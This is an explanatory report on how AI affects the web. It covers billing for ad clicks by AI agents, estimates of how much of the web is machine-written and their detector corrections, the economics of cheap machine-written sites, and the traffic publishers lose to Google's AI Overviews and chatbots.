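Google counts ad activity as valid only if it comes from "a real person with genuine interest" (Bjorke, 2025, *How we’re using AI in new ways to fight invalid traffic*). An AI agent is not a real person, even if it reflects someone's genuine interest. Google's list of invalid clicks includes activity from automated tools, and the industry counts declared AI crawlers as general invalid traffic, so neither is billable once a filter detects it. For agents acting on a person's behalf, the Media Rating Council's *MRC Guidance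 on Existing Standards for AI Use in Media Measurement* (2026) lists "human-involved" exposure among its gray areas. The MRC expects to finish new standards in phases by early 2027.

The case against charging for impressions is strong, because no person sees the ad and the sponsored-paragraph result suggests that an assistant seldom passes it on. The case against charging for clicks is less clear, because an agent that clicks a shop's ad may be about to buy there. It may also click on rival shops' ads, but people do that too. However, a fraudster could claim that his bots are shopping for customers, and the shop would pay for each click before learning whether there was a real customer. Affiliate commissions largely avoid this problem because they are usually paid only after a sale.

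To price ads shown to agents separately, advertisers would have to recognize the agents. Step Network (2026), a Danish advertising company, points out that buyers must respond to an auction within 200 to 1,400 milliseconds, while the scrolling and mouse movements that reveal an agent come seconds later. Detection may be poor even with more time. In a test by Resemble AI, which sells a rival product, six existing tools caught between 3.1% and 14.8% of disguised agents and its own caught at least 98.8%, according to *Bot tools caught 3.1% to 14.8% of disguised AI agents* (Rijo, 2026). The company didn't report the sample size or how often the tools wrongly flagged people, which matters because a tool that flagged every visitor would have scored 100%.

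Some advertisers would rather distinguish between agents than block them. The founder of a pillow company told Digiday, a trade publication, that visits from AI assistants lead to purchases several times as often as the average visit to the company's site, though some of these visits may come from people who clicked a link in a chatbot. Other buyers avoid sites where agents seem common. Wohl, of the news site Salon, complained to Digiday that buyers who see agent-like traffic stop spending on the site altogether, so it also loses ad revenue from human readers.

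## How much of the web is written by machines

Published estimates of how much of the web is machine-written run from 10% to 50%. Much of the difference comes from which pages researchers count, how much AI involvement makes a page count as machine-written, and whether they correct for their detector's mistakes. Bot detection relies on traces such as a network address or a browser's fingerprint, but researchers trying to tell whether a language model wrote a page usually have only the text. Many pages also mix human and machine writing. For example, a person can outline an article, have a chatbot draft it and then rewrite half of the draft.

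### How detectors work

Detectors come in two main designs. One is the supervised classifier, which developers train on texts labeled as written by people, edited by AI or generated by AI. The classifier learns which patterns of wording go with each label. It then gives each new text a score, and whoever runs it chooses the threshold above which a text is flagged. Pangram, a company that sells AI detection, builds its detectors this way and has released one, Open Pangram, for anyone to download.

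The other design needs no labeled examples. It measures perplexity, which is how badly a language model predicts a text, word by word. Text from language models usually has low perplexity, but some subjects are harder to predict than others, whoever writes about them. A detector called Binoculars allows for this by using two language models. It divides one model's perplexity on the text by how badly that model predicts the other model's choices at the same points. A low ratio means the text is about as predictable as machine writing on that subject would be.

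Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, tested both detector designs before using them on the web. Open Pangram and Binoculars each caught a little over 70% of English text written entirely by a model. On essays and scientific texts that recruited writers produced with current models, Open Pangram flagged 94% and Binoculars 34%. What counts as machine-written therefore depends partly on the detector.

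The researchers set each detector's threshold so that it would wrongly flag 1% of the human texts in a test set. They then ran the detectors on web pages archived before 2022, when hardly anyone published text from language models, so almost every flag was a mistake. Open Pangram flagged 4.5% of the English pages and 28.5% of the pages that combined English with another language. The mistakes clustered on particular sites, which suggests that page templates triggered them. The researchers also ran Pangram's commercial detector on 20,100 of the old pages. It flagged two, neither of which was among the 1,593 that Open Pangram had flagged. The commercial detector is more accurate, but it was too expensive to run on millions of pages.

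### Correcting the flagged share

A detector's accuracy has two parts. Sensitivity is the share of machine-written texts it catches, and specificity is the share of human texts it correctly leaves alone. The share of pages it flags, q, combines correct flags with false alarms. If p is the true share of machine-written pages, then

q = p × sensitivity + (1 − p) × (1 − specificity)

and solving for p gives

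p = (q + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

This is the Rogan–Gladen correction, which epidemiologists use for imperfect medical tests.

If 200 of 1,000 English pages are machine-written, a detector with Open Pangram's sensitivity of 72% and specificity of 95.5% catches 144 of them and wrongly flags 36 of the other 800. It therefore flags 180 pages, or 18%. The formula recovers the true share: (0.18 + 0.955 − 1) / (0.72 + 0.955 − 1) = 0.135 / 0.675 = 0.20.

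With these rates, the detector would flag 4.5% of pages on a web with no machine text, and only 38% if half of all pages were machine-written. The raw count is too high when the true share of machine-written pages is below about 14% and too low when it is above that, so an uncorrected series understates growth.

The same flagged share can correspond to very different true shares, depending on the kind of page. If the detector flags 30% of English-only pages, the corrected share is 38%. If it flags 30% of the bilingual pages, the corrected share is about 3%, because its specificity there is only 71.5% and false alarms account for nearly all the flags. On non-English text, Open Pangram's sensitivity was 36%, so a flagged share of 10% would mean a true share of about 28% even if there were no false alarms.

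The correction works for groups of pages but cannot determine whether a person wrote a particular page. In the example, 36 of the 180 flagged pages had human authors, but the formula cannot be used to identify them. Visokay and colleagues mention the Caine Prize for African Writing, which put its winning story under review in October 2026 after a journalist reported that a commercial detector had flagged nearly all of it. The author denies using AI.

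### The share of existing pages

Visokay and colleagues sampled 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl, a nonprofit that copies billions of public pages about once a month and publishes the archive. The sample covered 71 snapshots between January 2019 and August 2026 and left out pages with fewer than 500 characters of main text. They fitted a statistical model that estimates the error rates and the share of AI text together, instead of putting one pair of error rates into the formula. In the model, false-alarm rates could differ by language, page length, type of domain and position in the web's network of links.

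An estimated 23.6% of these pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026. The share rose by 4.6 percentage points a year from early 2023 to early 2025 and by 8.1 points a year after that. It was 29.5% on .com pages and about 6% on .edu and .gov pages. It was 32.8% on English-only pages and 17.0% on pages with no English. The non-English figure is less certain because it depends on a single detector that misses most non-English machine text, and estimates from other versions of the model range from 13% to 18%.

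AI text was more common on the least central sites than on the most central, as ranked by PageRank, which approximates the share of time that someone following links at random would spend on a site. In the most central tier, about 900 domains such as WordPress.org and the Internet Archive, 11.6% of pages contained AI text. In the least central tier, the figure was 27.5%. Sites at that end include a Swedish rabbit breeder and a dog-walking service in Louisville. The two least central tiers hold 99% of domains and about 70% of pages, and they account for 79% of the increase since December 2021.

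People therefore come across AI text less often than its share of pages suggests. Over the whole period, the most central tier held 4% of the pages but 30% of the random surfer's time. Weighting each tier's August 2026 rate by the surfer's time there gives a roughly 16% to 21% chance of landing on a page with AI text. This is only a rough guide, because real readers do not follow links at random.

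The published interval for the main estimate, 22.9% to 24.4%, understates the real uncertainty. Most alternative versions of the model gave similar estimates, between 22.3% and 24.2%, but they all assume that the detectors' error rates changed once, around the start of 2022, and then stayed the same. In a pilot on part of the data, the researchers let specificity drift from one snapshot to the next. The August 2026 estimate was then between 9% and 22%, and the data were not enough to determine which version was right. A rise in flags can mean more AI text or more false alarms, for example if people have picked up chatbots' phrasing, and no one has a set of recent web pages known to be human-written that could help tell the two apart.

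The estimate also depends on one detector, Open Pangram, more than the design suggests. Binoculars flagged only 8% to 13% of the recent pages that Open Pangram flagged, so it gave little independent confirmation.

### Why another study of the same archive found 10%

Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026), at the US-based Pew Research Center, also used Common Crawl and Open Pangram in *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* They drew 10,000 English pages from each of 49 snapshots and found signs of AI authorship on 10% of the pages from July 2026. Visokay and colleagues' estimate for English pages is more than three times as high, at 32.8%.

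Part of the gap comes from the page filter. Visokay and colleagues include only pages with at least 500 characters of main text, which are 58% of the pages in the archive, while Pew mentions no minimum length. If English pages pass the filter at the same rate and the shorter pages contain no AI text, 32.8% of the longer pages equals 19% of all pages.

Visokay and colleagues also ran the detector on only the main text of each page, while Pew ran it on the whole body. Including menus and footers that people wrote probably lowers the score of an AI-written article.

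The thresholds also differ. Open Pangram scores pages from 0 to 1, and the Pew Research Center flags a page at 0.2 or above, a threshold chosen to match the results of Pangram's commercial detector. Pew flagged about 1% of pages from before ChatGPT, compared with 4.5% of English pages in the other study. Pew's version produces fewer false positives but presumably misses more machine-written text.

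Pew also did not correct for its detector's errors. Correcting its 10% estimate for a specificity of 99% and a sensitivity of 72% gives 12.7%. If Pew's stricter settings catch only half of the machine text, the corrected figure is 18%, close to the 19% above. Missed machine text could plausibly explain the difference, but no one has measured the sensitivity of Pew's settings. Visokay and colleagues estimate that their detector would flag 13% to 19% of all English pages without the text filter. They write that this range "brackets" Pew's 10%, but 10% lies outside it.

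Pew compared Open Pangram with Pangram's commercial detector on 62,370 pages, and the two agreed on 96% of them. Much of that agreement could be due to chance, because two detectors that each flagged 5% of pages at random would agree on about 90% of them. Pew's 10% is best read as a low estimate for all English pages, and the 32.8% as an estimate for English pages with at least a paragraph of text.

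### Existing pages and new ones

Both studies' main figures cover existing pages, many of them older than ChatGPT. New pages contain far more machine text. When Bestvater and colleagues kept only pages with a publication date after ChatGPT's release, the July 2026 share was 35% instead of 10%.

That 35% comes from a small and unusual group, the 10% to 15% of pages that carry a publication date in their code. If the dated pages were typical, Pew's figures would imply that only about a quarter of the pages in the July snapshot were newer than ChatGPT, because with that share, 35% of new pages and 1% of old ones average out to 10% overall. If half of the pages were that new, only about 19% of new pages would show signs of AI.

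Dolezal and colleagues drew 33 monthly samples of new pages, from August 2022 to May 2025, from the Wayback Machine, the Internet Archive's collection of saved pages. They took the first saved copy of each page, allowed one page per site, and ran Pangram's commercial detector on the longest paragraph of each English page if it had at least 100 words. Their figure of roughly 35% for mid-2025 comes from these samples.

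Because of the one-page rule, a site with a million generated pages counts no more than a small site. A separate study, DeGenTWeb, examines the share of sites that consist mainly of generated text, which the 35% does not measure. Some of the "new" pages may be old ones that the Archive was slow to find, which would make the share too low. The researchers also did not correct for detector errors. In their tests, the detector made no mistakes on texts longer than 50 words, but they used only 20 machine texts and 20 human texts at each length. A detector that misses 10% of texts would still get 20 right about 12% of the time.

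The longest record of new articles is in *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans*, published in May 2026 by the marketing agency Graphite. The agency ran three companies' detectors on 55,400 random English articles from Common Crawl, dated between January 2020 and March 2026. It counted an article as machine-written if the detector attributed most of it to AI, with some allowance for mixed articles, and averaged the three results. The share reached 36% a year after ChatGPT's release and 48% after two years, then levelled off. It was 49.6% in the first quarter of 2025, 50.9% in the last quarter of that year and 49.9% in the first quarter of 2026.

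| Study | Pages counted | What counts as AI | Period | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visokay and colleagues | Existing pages in all languages, 500 characters or more | Generated or edited | August 2026 | 23.6% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | Existing English pages | Score of 0.2 or more | July 2026 | 10% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | English pages dated after ChatGPT's release | Score of 0.2 or more | July 2026 | 35% |
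| Dolezal and colleagues | Newly archived English pages, one per site | Generated or assisted | By mid-2025 | About 35% |
| Graphite | New English articles | Mostly AI text | Early 2026 | 49.9% |

All of these are far below the 2022 forecast by Europol, the European Union's police agency. Europol estimated that AI would generate 90% of online content by 2026, according to Axios' *AI writing hasn't overwhelmed the web yet* (2025).

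All four studies used Pangram detectors, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be with four unrelated tools. Graphite's results are somewhat reassuring, because detectors from two other companies showed a similar trend.

Detector errors can hardly explain Graphite's 50% figure. Each of the three detectors flagged fewer than 2% of the 15,700 articles from before ChatGPT as AI-generated, and each missed fewer than 2% of 6,000 articles that Graphite generated with recent models. Correcting 49.9% for those error rates gives 49.6%. The figure reflects the sample, which includes only dated pages with code that marks them as articles. Publishers who add such code probably care more than most about being found in search. Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* (2026) points out that many articles now have both human and machine authors, which the 50% figure doesn't show.

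The evidence that the share of machine-written articles has plateaued is weaker than the evidence for the share itself. Graphite tested articles straight from a model, not drafts that someone had reworked. If publishers have become better at disguising machine text, the flagged share could stay flat while the true share rises. Graphite instead attributes the plateau to publishers finding that machine-written articles do badly in search.

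The machine-written share of the whole archive keeps rising as long as new pages contain more machine text than old ones, so a plateau in new articles is consistent with the faster growth that Visokay and colleagues found. The yearly rise is roughly the fraction of pages that are new or rewritten that year, multiplied by the difference between the machine-written share of those pages and that of the whole archive. Visokay and colleagues' English-only figure rose from about 16% in January 2025 to 32.8% in August 2026, or 10.8 points a year. If half of new pages were machine-written throughout that period, about 40% of the archive's English pages would have to be new or rewritten each year to produce that rise.

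That is a lot of turnover, so there may be other causes too. Most of the growth came from sites with few links to them, such as those of small businesses. Graphite sampled only articles, so its data leaves out these sites' service and product pages. Articles may have leveled off while those pages are still changing. Owners can also rewrite an old page with a chatbot, which adds to the stock of AI-written pages without producing a newly dated article.

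### Six beliefs about machine text

Dolezal and colleagues also tested how the spread of AI text affects the web. They surveyed 853 US adults about six common beliefs, with about 300 people judging each. For each belief, they then chose something to measure in the monthly samples and checked whether it rose or fell with that month's share of AI text. A correlation of 1 or −1 would mean a perfect relationship, and 0 would mean none. The p-value is the chance of seeing a correlation at least as strong as the one observed if there were no real relationship.

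| Belief: as AI text spreads... | Adults who agreed | Measure | Correlation | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The range of ideas shrinks | 60.9% | Similarity of meaning between pages | 0.47 | 0.004 |
| False information becomes more common | 75.1% | Share of claims that fact-checkers refuted | −0.19 | 0.27 |
| Writing becomes sanitized and cheerful | 72.0% | Share of pages with a positive tone | 0.56 | 0.0003 |
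| Articles link to fewer outside sources | 69.9% | Links per 1,000 words | −0.12 | 0.48 |
| Text gets longer and says less | 60.7% | How well the text compresses | −0.02 | 0.89 |
| Individual styles disappear | 83.0% | Overlap in three-character sequences | 0.24 | 0.17 |

(The Dolezal and colleagues percentages for the belief about false information add up to 110%, so one of them is a misprint.)

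Most of the adults agreed with all six beliefs, but only similarity of ideas and positive tone rose significantly. Both increases would remain significant under a stricter threshold that allows for six tests. Excluding neutral answers, 88.3% of people who rarely use AI agreed with the beliefs, compared with 76.2% of regular users.

A correlation across months cannot separate the effect of AI text from that of anything else that changed between 2022 and 2025, so a direct comparison of pages is better evidence. The pages that the detector attributed to AI scored 0.70 on average for positive sentiment, compared with 0.34 for the others, and they were 33% more similar to one another. But the two groups may also contain different kinds of page. AI text is far more common on .com pages than on .gov pages, and a business would describe itself positively even without AI.

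The similarity result is also small in absolute terms. On a scale where identical texts score 1, the average similarity between two pages was 0.070 for AI pages and 0.053 for the others, so two random pages had little in common in either group. The measure compares the meaning of whole texts, so a rise may reflect more pages covering the same subjects. That differs from the surveyed belief, which was about unique ideas and diverse viewpoints.

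The test of factual accuracy was too weak to show that people are wrong to worry. Fifty annotators each checked claims from five articles, so the test covered at most 250 articles, or about eight a month. With up to five claims per article, each month's error rate is based on at most about 40 claims. If 5% of claims were false, chance alone would typically move a month's rate by about 3.5 percentage points. The researchers also counted a claim as an error only if evidence contradicted it. Details invented by a language model often appear in no source, so annotators would mark them "not enough evidence" and they would not be counted.

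The link measure has a different problem. The researchers removed menus and footers and then counted every remaining link, whether it led to a source, a shop or another page on the same site. A machine-written review full of affiliate links would score as well as a carefully sourced article.

The survey also covered the belief that texts are getting longer while saying less. To test it, the researchers measured how much a standard compression program could shrink the text, but they did not report word counts. Such programs save space by replacing repeated strings of characters, so they detect repetition. A page that says very little in varied words can compress poorly.

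Style may be what the similarity measure captures least well. Two pages share many three-character sequences when they use the same common words or discuss the same subject, which has little to do with an author's voice. Bestvater and colleagues counted specific habits instead, on pages dated after ChatGPT's release. Between early 2023 and the first half of 2026, em dashes rose from 5.8 to 11.2 per 10,000 words, and commas before the last item in a list rose from 34 to 56. The use of a set of words that chatbots favor, such as "delve" and "tapestry", more than doubled, though most of that rise came before the end of 2023, and the set also includes ordinary words such as "key" and "significant". These habits are much more widely shared than in 2023, which gives some support to the 83% of adults who think individual styles are disappearing.

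## Why machine-written sites pay, and why other publishers earn less

Advertising pays for an article once enough people have visited it. If a publisher earns a steady sum for every thousand visits, the number it needs is

visits needed = cost per article ÷ income per thousand visits × 1,000

As an illustration, suppose two publishers each earn $5 per thousand visits. One pays a writer $100 for an article and needs 20,000 visits to recover the cost, while the other generates an article with a language model for ten cents and needs 20 visits.

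*Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan, 2026) estimates that a publisher earns roughly $9 to $31 in ad income per thousand page views, assuming about five ad slots per page. At those rates, the $100 article needs between 3,200 and 11,100 views to cover its cost, and the ten-cent article needs between 3 and 11. Whatever the rate, the ten-cent article needs a thousandth as many views because it costs a thousandth as much.

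### Many pages with few readers each

A budget of $1,000 buys ten of the $100 articles or 10,000 of the ten-cent ones. At $5 per thousand visits, the publisher needs 200,000 visits to recover the money either way. Each of the ten articles has to attract 20,000 visits, so it must cover a popular subject on which established sites already compete. A $100 article would lose money on a question that only a few dozen people ask, such as how to descale one discontinued model of kettle, but a ten-cent page needs only 20 visits to recover its cost.

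The owner of the 10,000 pages also doesn't have to guess which subjects will succeed. If nine pages in ten never get a visitor, the other thousand still need only 200 visits each.

The ten cents leaves out hosting and, more importantly, checking. If someone paid $30 an hour spends ten minutes reading each page before publication, the page costs $5.10 and needs 1,020 visits to break even instead of 20. Most of the advantage therefore depends on publishing pages that no one at the site has read. The advantage also shrinks as others copy the method, because more pages compete for the same few dozen readers. Owners have a reason to keep adding pages until the next one would earn only about ten cents.

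### How DeGenTWeb classifies whole sites

He and Govindan (2026), in *DeGenTWeb*, and their colleagues looked for sites whose informational text comes mostly from language models, with little human input. They judged whole sites because detectors make too many mistakes on single pages. If one source wrote most of a site, the correct verdicts eventually outnumber the wrong ones. Their method has four steps:

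1. Sample pages from the site and extract the main text, without menus and footers.
2. Discard pages with too little English text (under 200 tokens, or about 150 words), pages made of lists or fragments, and pages that mostly repeat text from elsewhere on the site. Only sites with 15 pages left go further.
3. Run Binoculars, the detector that compares two models' predictions, on each page.
4. Reduce the page scores to nine numbers that mark off each tenth of their range, and feed these to a simple classifier that sorts the site into one of two groups.

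To train and test the classifier, the researchers took 10,000 sites that Common Crawl had archived in 2014, before modern language models. They made machine-written versions of 1,172 of them by having a model describe each page briefly and write a new page from the description alone. In nine out of ten trials, the classifier wrongly flagged at most 0.12% of the human sites and missed at most 1.5% of the machine-written ones. One false alarm was a site that hosts the Bible, which language models predict easily because it appears so often in their training data. The classifier almost never flagged sites whose human text a model had only polished, so its "machine-written" category is narrower than the "generated or edited" category counted in the previous section.

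The classifier labeled 7.3% of 117,069 sites archived between 2020 and July 2026 as machine-written. The share was much higher among new sites. It was 2.0% for sites whose earliest sampled page dated from the second half of 2022, 25.0% for those from the first half of 2025 and 20.9% for those from early 2026.

The last figure comes from a sample of 2,839 sites, so chance alone could move it by about 1.5 percentage points in either direction. That probably doesn't explain the whole drop from 25.0%. A more likely cause is that the classifier can't recognize text from the newest models. In mid-2025 it detected nearly all the test sites that the researchers had built with the AI site builder from Wix, a web-hosting company. After Wix overhauled the builder in September 2026, the classifier detected none of 67 new sites. It also missed every test site made with GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-5.5,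 Claude Opus 5.5 or Kimi K3, though there were only seven sites per model.

Pangram's commercial detector did recognize all the new Wix sites. Running it on 100,000 sites would have cost over $100,000, compared with about $300 for Binoculars, so He and Govindan used Binoculars and treat their figures as lower bounds. That is reasonable for the sites they could classify, but only 9% of the sites they sampled had enough prose to qualify. Sites that have only a few pages, or that load their text through scripts, are mostly missing.

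Many machine-written sites are older than ChatGPT. The researchers had dated pages from before and after its launch for 34,172 sites, and on 14% of them the later pages scored as clearly more machine-like. When they shuffled the dates at random, only about 1% of sites met the same test. Some owners seem to have kept their subject but changed how they produce posts. One site about employee benefits kept the same author name, but its later posts are shorter and more formulaic. Other owners took over abandoned addresses. CGS.org belonged to the nonprofit Center for Governmental Studies in 1997 and later carried generic posts on subjects from weather to tattoos.

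Between February and August 2025, the group also searched Bing for the titles of 10,000 random wikiHow articles, all how-to questions, and collected the top 20 results for each. They could classify 18,169 of the sites and labeled 13.6% of them machine-written. For 43.8% of the queries, at least one of the first ten results led to such a site. Machine-written sites had a median position of 12, compared with 11 for the others, so Bing ranked them barely lower. Low-cost informational pages concentrate on how-to questions, so the figure would probably be lower for searches about news or for a particular company. An earlier pilot by the same group, *Did I Just Browse A Website Written by LLMs?* (He, Govindan and Madhyastha, 2025), used 2,000 queries and got about 10%.

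### What machine-written sites sell

To see how the sites make money, He and Govindan then searched up to three pages per site for ad code, affiliate links and mailing-list tools, and had a language model categorize each site. In the Common Crawl sample, 79.6% of machine-written sites had a clear financial incentive, compared with 59.9% of the others. In the Bing sample the two shares were about equal, perhaps because sites that rank for how-to questions tend to be commercial whoever writes them.

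| Feature | Machine-written sites | Other sites |
|---|---|---|
| Clear financial incentive (Common Crawl sample) | 79.6% | 59.9% |
| Google AdSense | 16.9% | 12.1% |
| Ezoic, another entry-level ad service | 2.4% | 0.9% |
| More selective or advanced ad services | 3.7% | 6.3% |
| Subscription or donation links | 3.1% | 8.6% |
| Newsletter and mailing-list tools | 2.3% | 7.1% |

The last two rows fit the break-even rule. A newsletter is worth running if readers come back, but a site that needs 20 visits per page can break even on visitors who arrive once from a search engine. The gap in subscriptions and newsletters appeared in every category of site, so it isn't just due to shops and plumbers having no use for them.

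Only about one machine-written site in six carried AdSense, so most of these sites aren't advertising farms. The largest group, 3,578 of the 10,070 examined, sells services, and it includes plumbers, heating contractors and clinics with an appointment form. The financial incentive for such sites is often to attract customers. If one visitor in 500 hires the plumber and each job brings $200 in profit, a thousand visits are worth $400, and a page that costs ten cents pays for itself if it has a one-in-four chance of attracting a single visitor. Personal and organizational sites made up only 2% of the machine-written group but 20% of the others.

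The clearest example of the advertising model is a cluster of 18 sites that share one AdSense account, so the same person or company collects the money. The sites cover recipes, home and lifestyle, and each keeps to one narrow subject, such as eggs. Every article on a site carries the name of a single invented author with an AI-generated portrait. Each site holds between 8,358 and 26,316 posts, and together they hold more than 290,000. At the illustrative ten cents a post, those posts would cost $29,000, and ad revenue of $5 per thousand visits would cover that if the average post drew 20 visits. At $100 a post, they would cost $29 million. The researchers couldn't see the account's earnings, so they don't know whether the owner has made a profit.

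Such pages can also make money without advertising. Another group of 32 near-identical sites carries no ads or affiliate links, but all of them link to sites in SAPE, a Russian network whose members pay for links to raise their search rankings.

### Sites made for advertising

In 2023 the ANA and other trade bodies listed the usual signs of a "made for advertising" site: many ads for the amount of content, ad slots that reload every few seconds, generic articles written to a template, and a large share of visitors arriving through paid links. Such sites existed before ChatGPT, and many relied on cheap freelancers. A machine-written site with few ads isn't a "made for advertising" site.

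A publisher that buys visitors has to cover the cost of each article from what is left after paying for the visits. Suppose a site shows so many ads that it earns $20 per thousand visits, and it pays $15 per thousand to attract them through sensational links on other sites. It keeps $5. A $100 article again needs 20,000 visits to break even and a ten-cent one needs 20, but now the owner can buy those visits as long as each one earns more than it costs.

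These sites can do well on the measures that advertisers check. The visitors are human, the ads are on screen, and the price is low, so software set to buy cheap viewable impressions will buy them there. In 2023 the ANA audited $123 million of spending by 21 of its members and found that made-for-advertising sites received 15% of the money and 21% of the impressions, so an impression on those sites cost about a third less than one elsewhere.

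Advertisers responded by excluding such sites, and the ANA found in later benchmarks that much smaller shares of ad spending went to them. But those benchmarks cover only advertisers who volunteer, and a small company that lets a buying program choose where its ads run may still be spending closer to the 2023 share on such sites.

### Visits lost to AI answers

Publishers who pay writers have a second problem, which would exist even without machine-written sites. Google now writes its own summary, called an AI Overview, above the results of many searches, with links to the pages it drew on. *Free to Leave, Choosing to Stay* (Liu, 2026) cites an estimate by the analytics company Similarweb that an AI Overview appeared on 43% of US searches by mid-2026, up from 15% a year earlier.

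Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025) analysed the browsing records of 900 US adults for March 2025. When a Google results page had an AI summary, people clicked an ordinary result on 8% of visits and a source cited in the summary on 1%. When the page had no summary, they clicked an ordinary result on 15% of visits.

Those percentages alone don't show that the summaries caused the drop, since Google tends to show summaries for questions, which may need fewer clicks anyway. The researchers also reran the searches in April to see which ones produced a summary, so they didn't always know what a person had seen in March. Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026) followed up in *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, comparing searches of similar length and form and allowing for each person's habits. The odds of a click were still about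 half as high with a summary, but the researchers did not claim that the summaries caused the difference.

An experiment settles most of that doubt. For *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, Agarwal and Sen (2026) recruited 1,065 US users of Chrome on desktop computers to install a browser extension for two weeks. For a randomly chosen group, the extension removed AI Overviews and moved the other results up to fill the gap. Another group saw Google as usual. On searches that triggered an AI Overview, people clicked on ordinary results 0.61 times per search when the extension hid it and 0.38 times when it didn't. On other searches the groups behaved alike, as expected if the AI Overviews caused the difference. Agarwal and Sen's later analysis, described in the University of Chicago publication ProMarket, put the loss of clicks at 39.8%.

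AI Overviews appeared on about 42% of searches in the experiment. If those searches would otherwise have produced as many clicks as the rest, AI Overviews reduced total clicks to ordinary results by about 17%. Publishers lost readers, but clicks on Google's sponsored links apparently didn't change. The participants were active desktop users recruited through a survey platform, and the result may differ on phones.

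The effect on one well-known site was much smaller. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan compared visits from search engines to about half a million English Wikipedia articles with visits to the same articles in German or French. Google made AI Overviews standard in the United States in May 2024 but not in Europe until 2025. From May to December 2024, English visits fell by 5.45% relative to German and 4.82% relative to French. (An earlier version reported a fall of about 15%, and people still quote that number.)

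Only about 40% of English Wikipedia's traffic comes from the United States, so if American readers accounted for the whole decline, their search visits fell by about 13%. That is probably too high, since Google was adding other countries during the same months. The estimate also depends on English and European reading habits not drifting apart for other reasons. In the paper's test, it would lose statistical significance if the editions had diverged after May by somewhat more than 40% of their largest earlier divergence. The choice of control also matters, as a comparison with Japanese gave a fall of 16.5%.

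According to *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026), visits from Google to members of Digital Content Next, a US association of large publishers, fell by a median of 10% over eight weeks in mid-2025 compared with a year earlier. Twice as many members reported a decline as a gain. These publishers have an interest in the dispute, and the year-on-year comparison also reflects changes in Google's rankings and in the news. Still, the 10% fall lies between the Wikipedia result and the experiment's. The discussion site Reddit, which AI Overviews cite often, is an exception. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan mention a study in which comments in Reddit communities rose after AI Overviews began to draw on them.

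Chatbots send even fewer readers to outside sites than search engines do. Users visit an outside site in 5.4% of ChatGPT sessions, compared with 31.1% of Google queries, according to *AI Search as an Information Intermediary* (2026). A session may contain several questions, so the gap per question is probably wider.

### Pages taken for each reader sent

The crawl-to-refer ratio describes the same exchange from the server's side. Cloudflare counts a visitor as sent by a company only when the browser reports having come from that company's site. Belson gives the range for 2025:

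| Company | Pages crawled per visitor sent, 2025 |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | Up to 500,000 early in the year, later about 25,000 to 100,000 |
| OpenAI | Up to 3,700 |
| Perplexity | Over 700 at its peak, below 200 from September |
| Microsoft | Weekly peaks of about 50 to 70 |
| Google | From 3 to 30 and back to 3 |
| DuckDuckGo | Below 1 until October, then about 1.5 |

The ratio is a poor measure of lost readers. Google's ratio rose tenfold between January and April 2025, but its crawler's share of page requests more than quadrupled over about the same period, so much of the increase came from extra crawling. Anthropic's early figures were erratic because so few visitors came from Claude that a small change in their number changed the ratio a lot. Visits from phone apps often don't report where they came from, so the ratio counts too few visitors from every chatbot.

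### Google's replies and the right to leave

Google says AI Overviews help publishers. It argues that people search more when searching is easier, that the links in each summary lead them to useful pages, and that the visitors who do click are of higher quality. Agarwal and Sen tested these claims. People who saw AI Overviews didn't search more often. When they clicked through to other sites, they stayed no longer and were no less likely to leave at once. When the extension hid AI Overviews, people didn't find searching harder or the results worse. This last finding is weaker than the click data because it comes from a survey after only two weeks.

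Publishers also complained that they had no good way to keep their text out of AI Overviews. A site could do so only by leaving Google Search or giving up the descriptive text under its links, and either way it lost readers. The education company Chegg and the magazine publisher Penske Media sued Google over this in 2025. A US court dismissed both suits in 2026, and the companies have appealed. In June 2026 the UK's Competition and Markets Authority ordered Google to let publishers refuse, and from August 31 Google let any site worldwide opt out of its AI features without losing its place in ordinary search.

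Hardly any sites left AI Overviews. Only a site's owner can see the setting, so Liu looked for sites that kept their search ranking but were no longer cited in AI Overviews. Liu expected the first departures to come from the 22,000 sites in the sample that already blocked AI crawlers. A week after the change, more than 99.5% of the blocking sites with full records were still cited. Eleven weeks later, the share of blocking sites that went uncited had not risen compared with either their own past or 180,000 sites that blocked nothing.

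Blocking is an imperfect sign that a site wants to leave, since nearly two thirds of the sites that refused Google's AI training did so through a one-click Cloudflare option. But the two publishers that had sued Google were also cited as often as before. Publishers probably stay because one that left on its own would achieve little. Google would write the summary from other pages, and the site would lose its citation while readers still got their answer from the summary. Publishers might gain if they all withheld their work, but each one does better by staying.

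### Charging crawlers

Publishers can ask AI companies for money if those companies don't send them readers. In July 2025 Cloudflare began testing Pay Per Crawl, which lets site owners set a price per page. When a participating crawler requests a page, Cloudflare answers with the price and the code "402 Payment Required", which the web's designers reserved decades ago. If the crawler repeats its request with an agreement to pay, Cloudflare delivers the page, collects the money and passes it to the site owner.

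The amounts are likely to be small for most sites. Suppose the kettle blog charges a tenth of a cent per page and the training crawler from the earlier example keeps fetching 300 pages a day. The blog earns 30 cents a day, or $9 a month. That is less than a fifth of the $49 a month it lost in the example where a search engine answered the descaling question itself. A crawler's operator can also refuse to pay, since other sites offer similar text for free. Bots that pass themselves off as ordinary browsers avoid the charge unless Cloudflare recognizes them. And a site can't sensibly charge Googlebot, because the same crawler feeds Google Search.

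Earnings are better documented for a different arrangement, in which Google pays publishers for using their content in its answers rather than for crawling it. Davies and Guaglione (2026), in *Google rolls out pay-per-value AI licensing program to publishers*, describe a pilot that pays when Google judges that a publisher's content contributed significantly to an answer. Publishers see a monthly sum but not how Google calculated it. Google calls the pilot an early test of how to reward high-quality content, while critics told the reporters that it looks like legal cover. The Information's *Google Is Paying About 100 Digital Publishers for AI Overviews* gives the number of participants as about 100. Slashdot's *Google Reportedly Tests Paying Publishers For AI Search Results* (2026) cites the same report for the earnings of two publishers, one of which received more than $1 million over a year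 and the other about $50,000 to $60,000.

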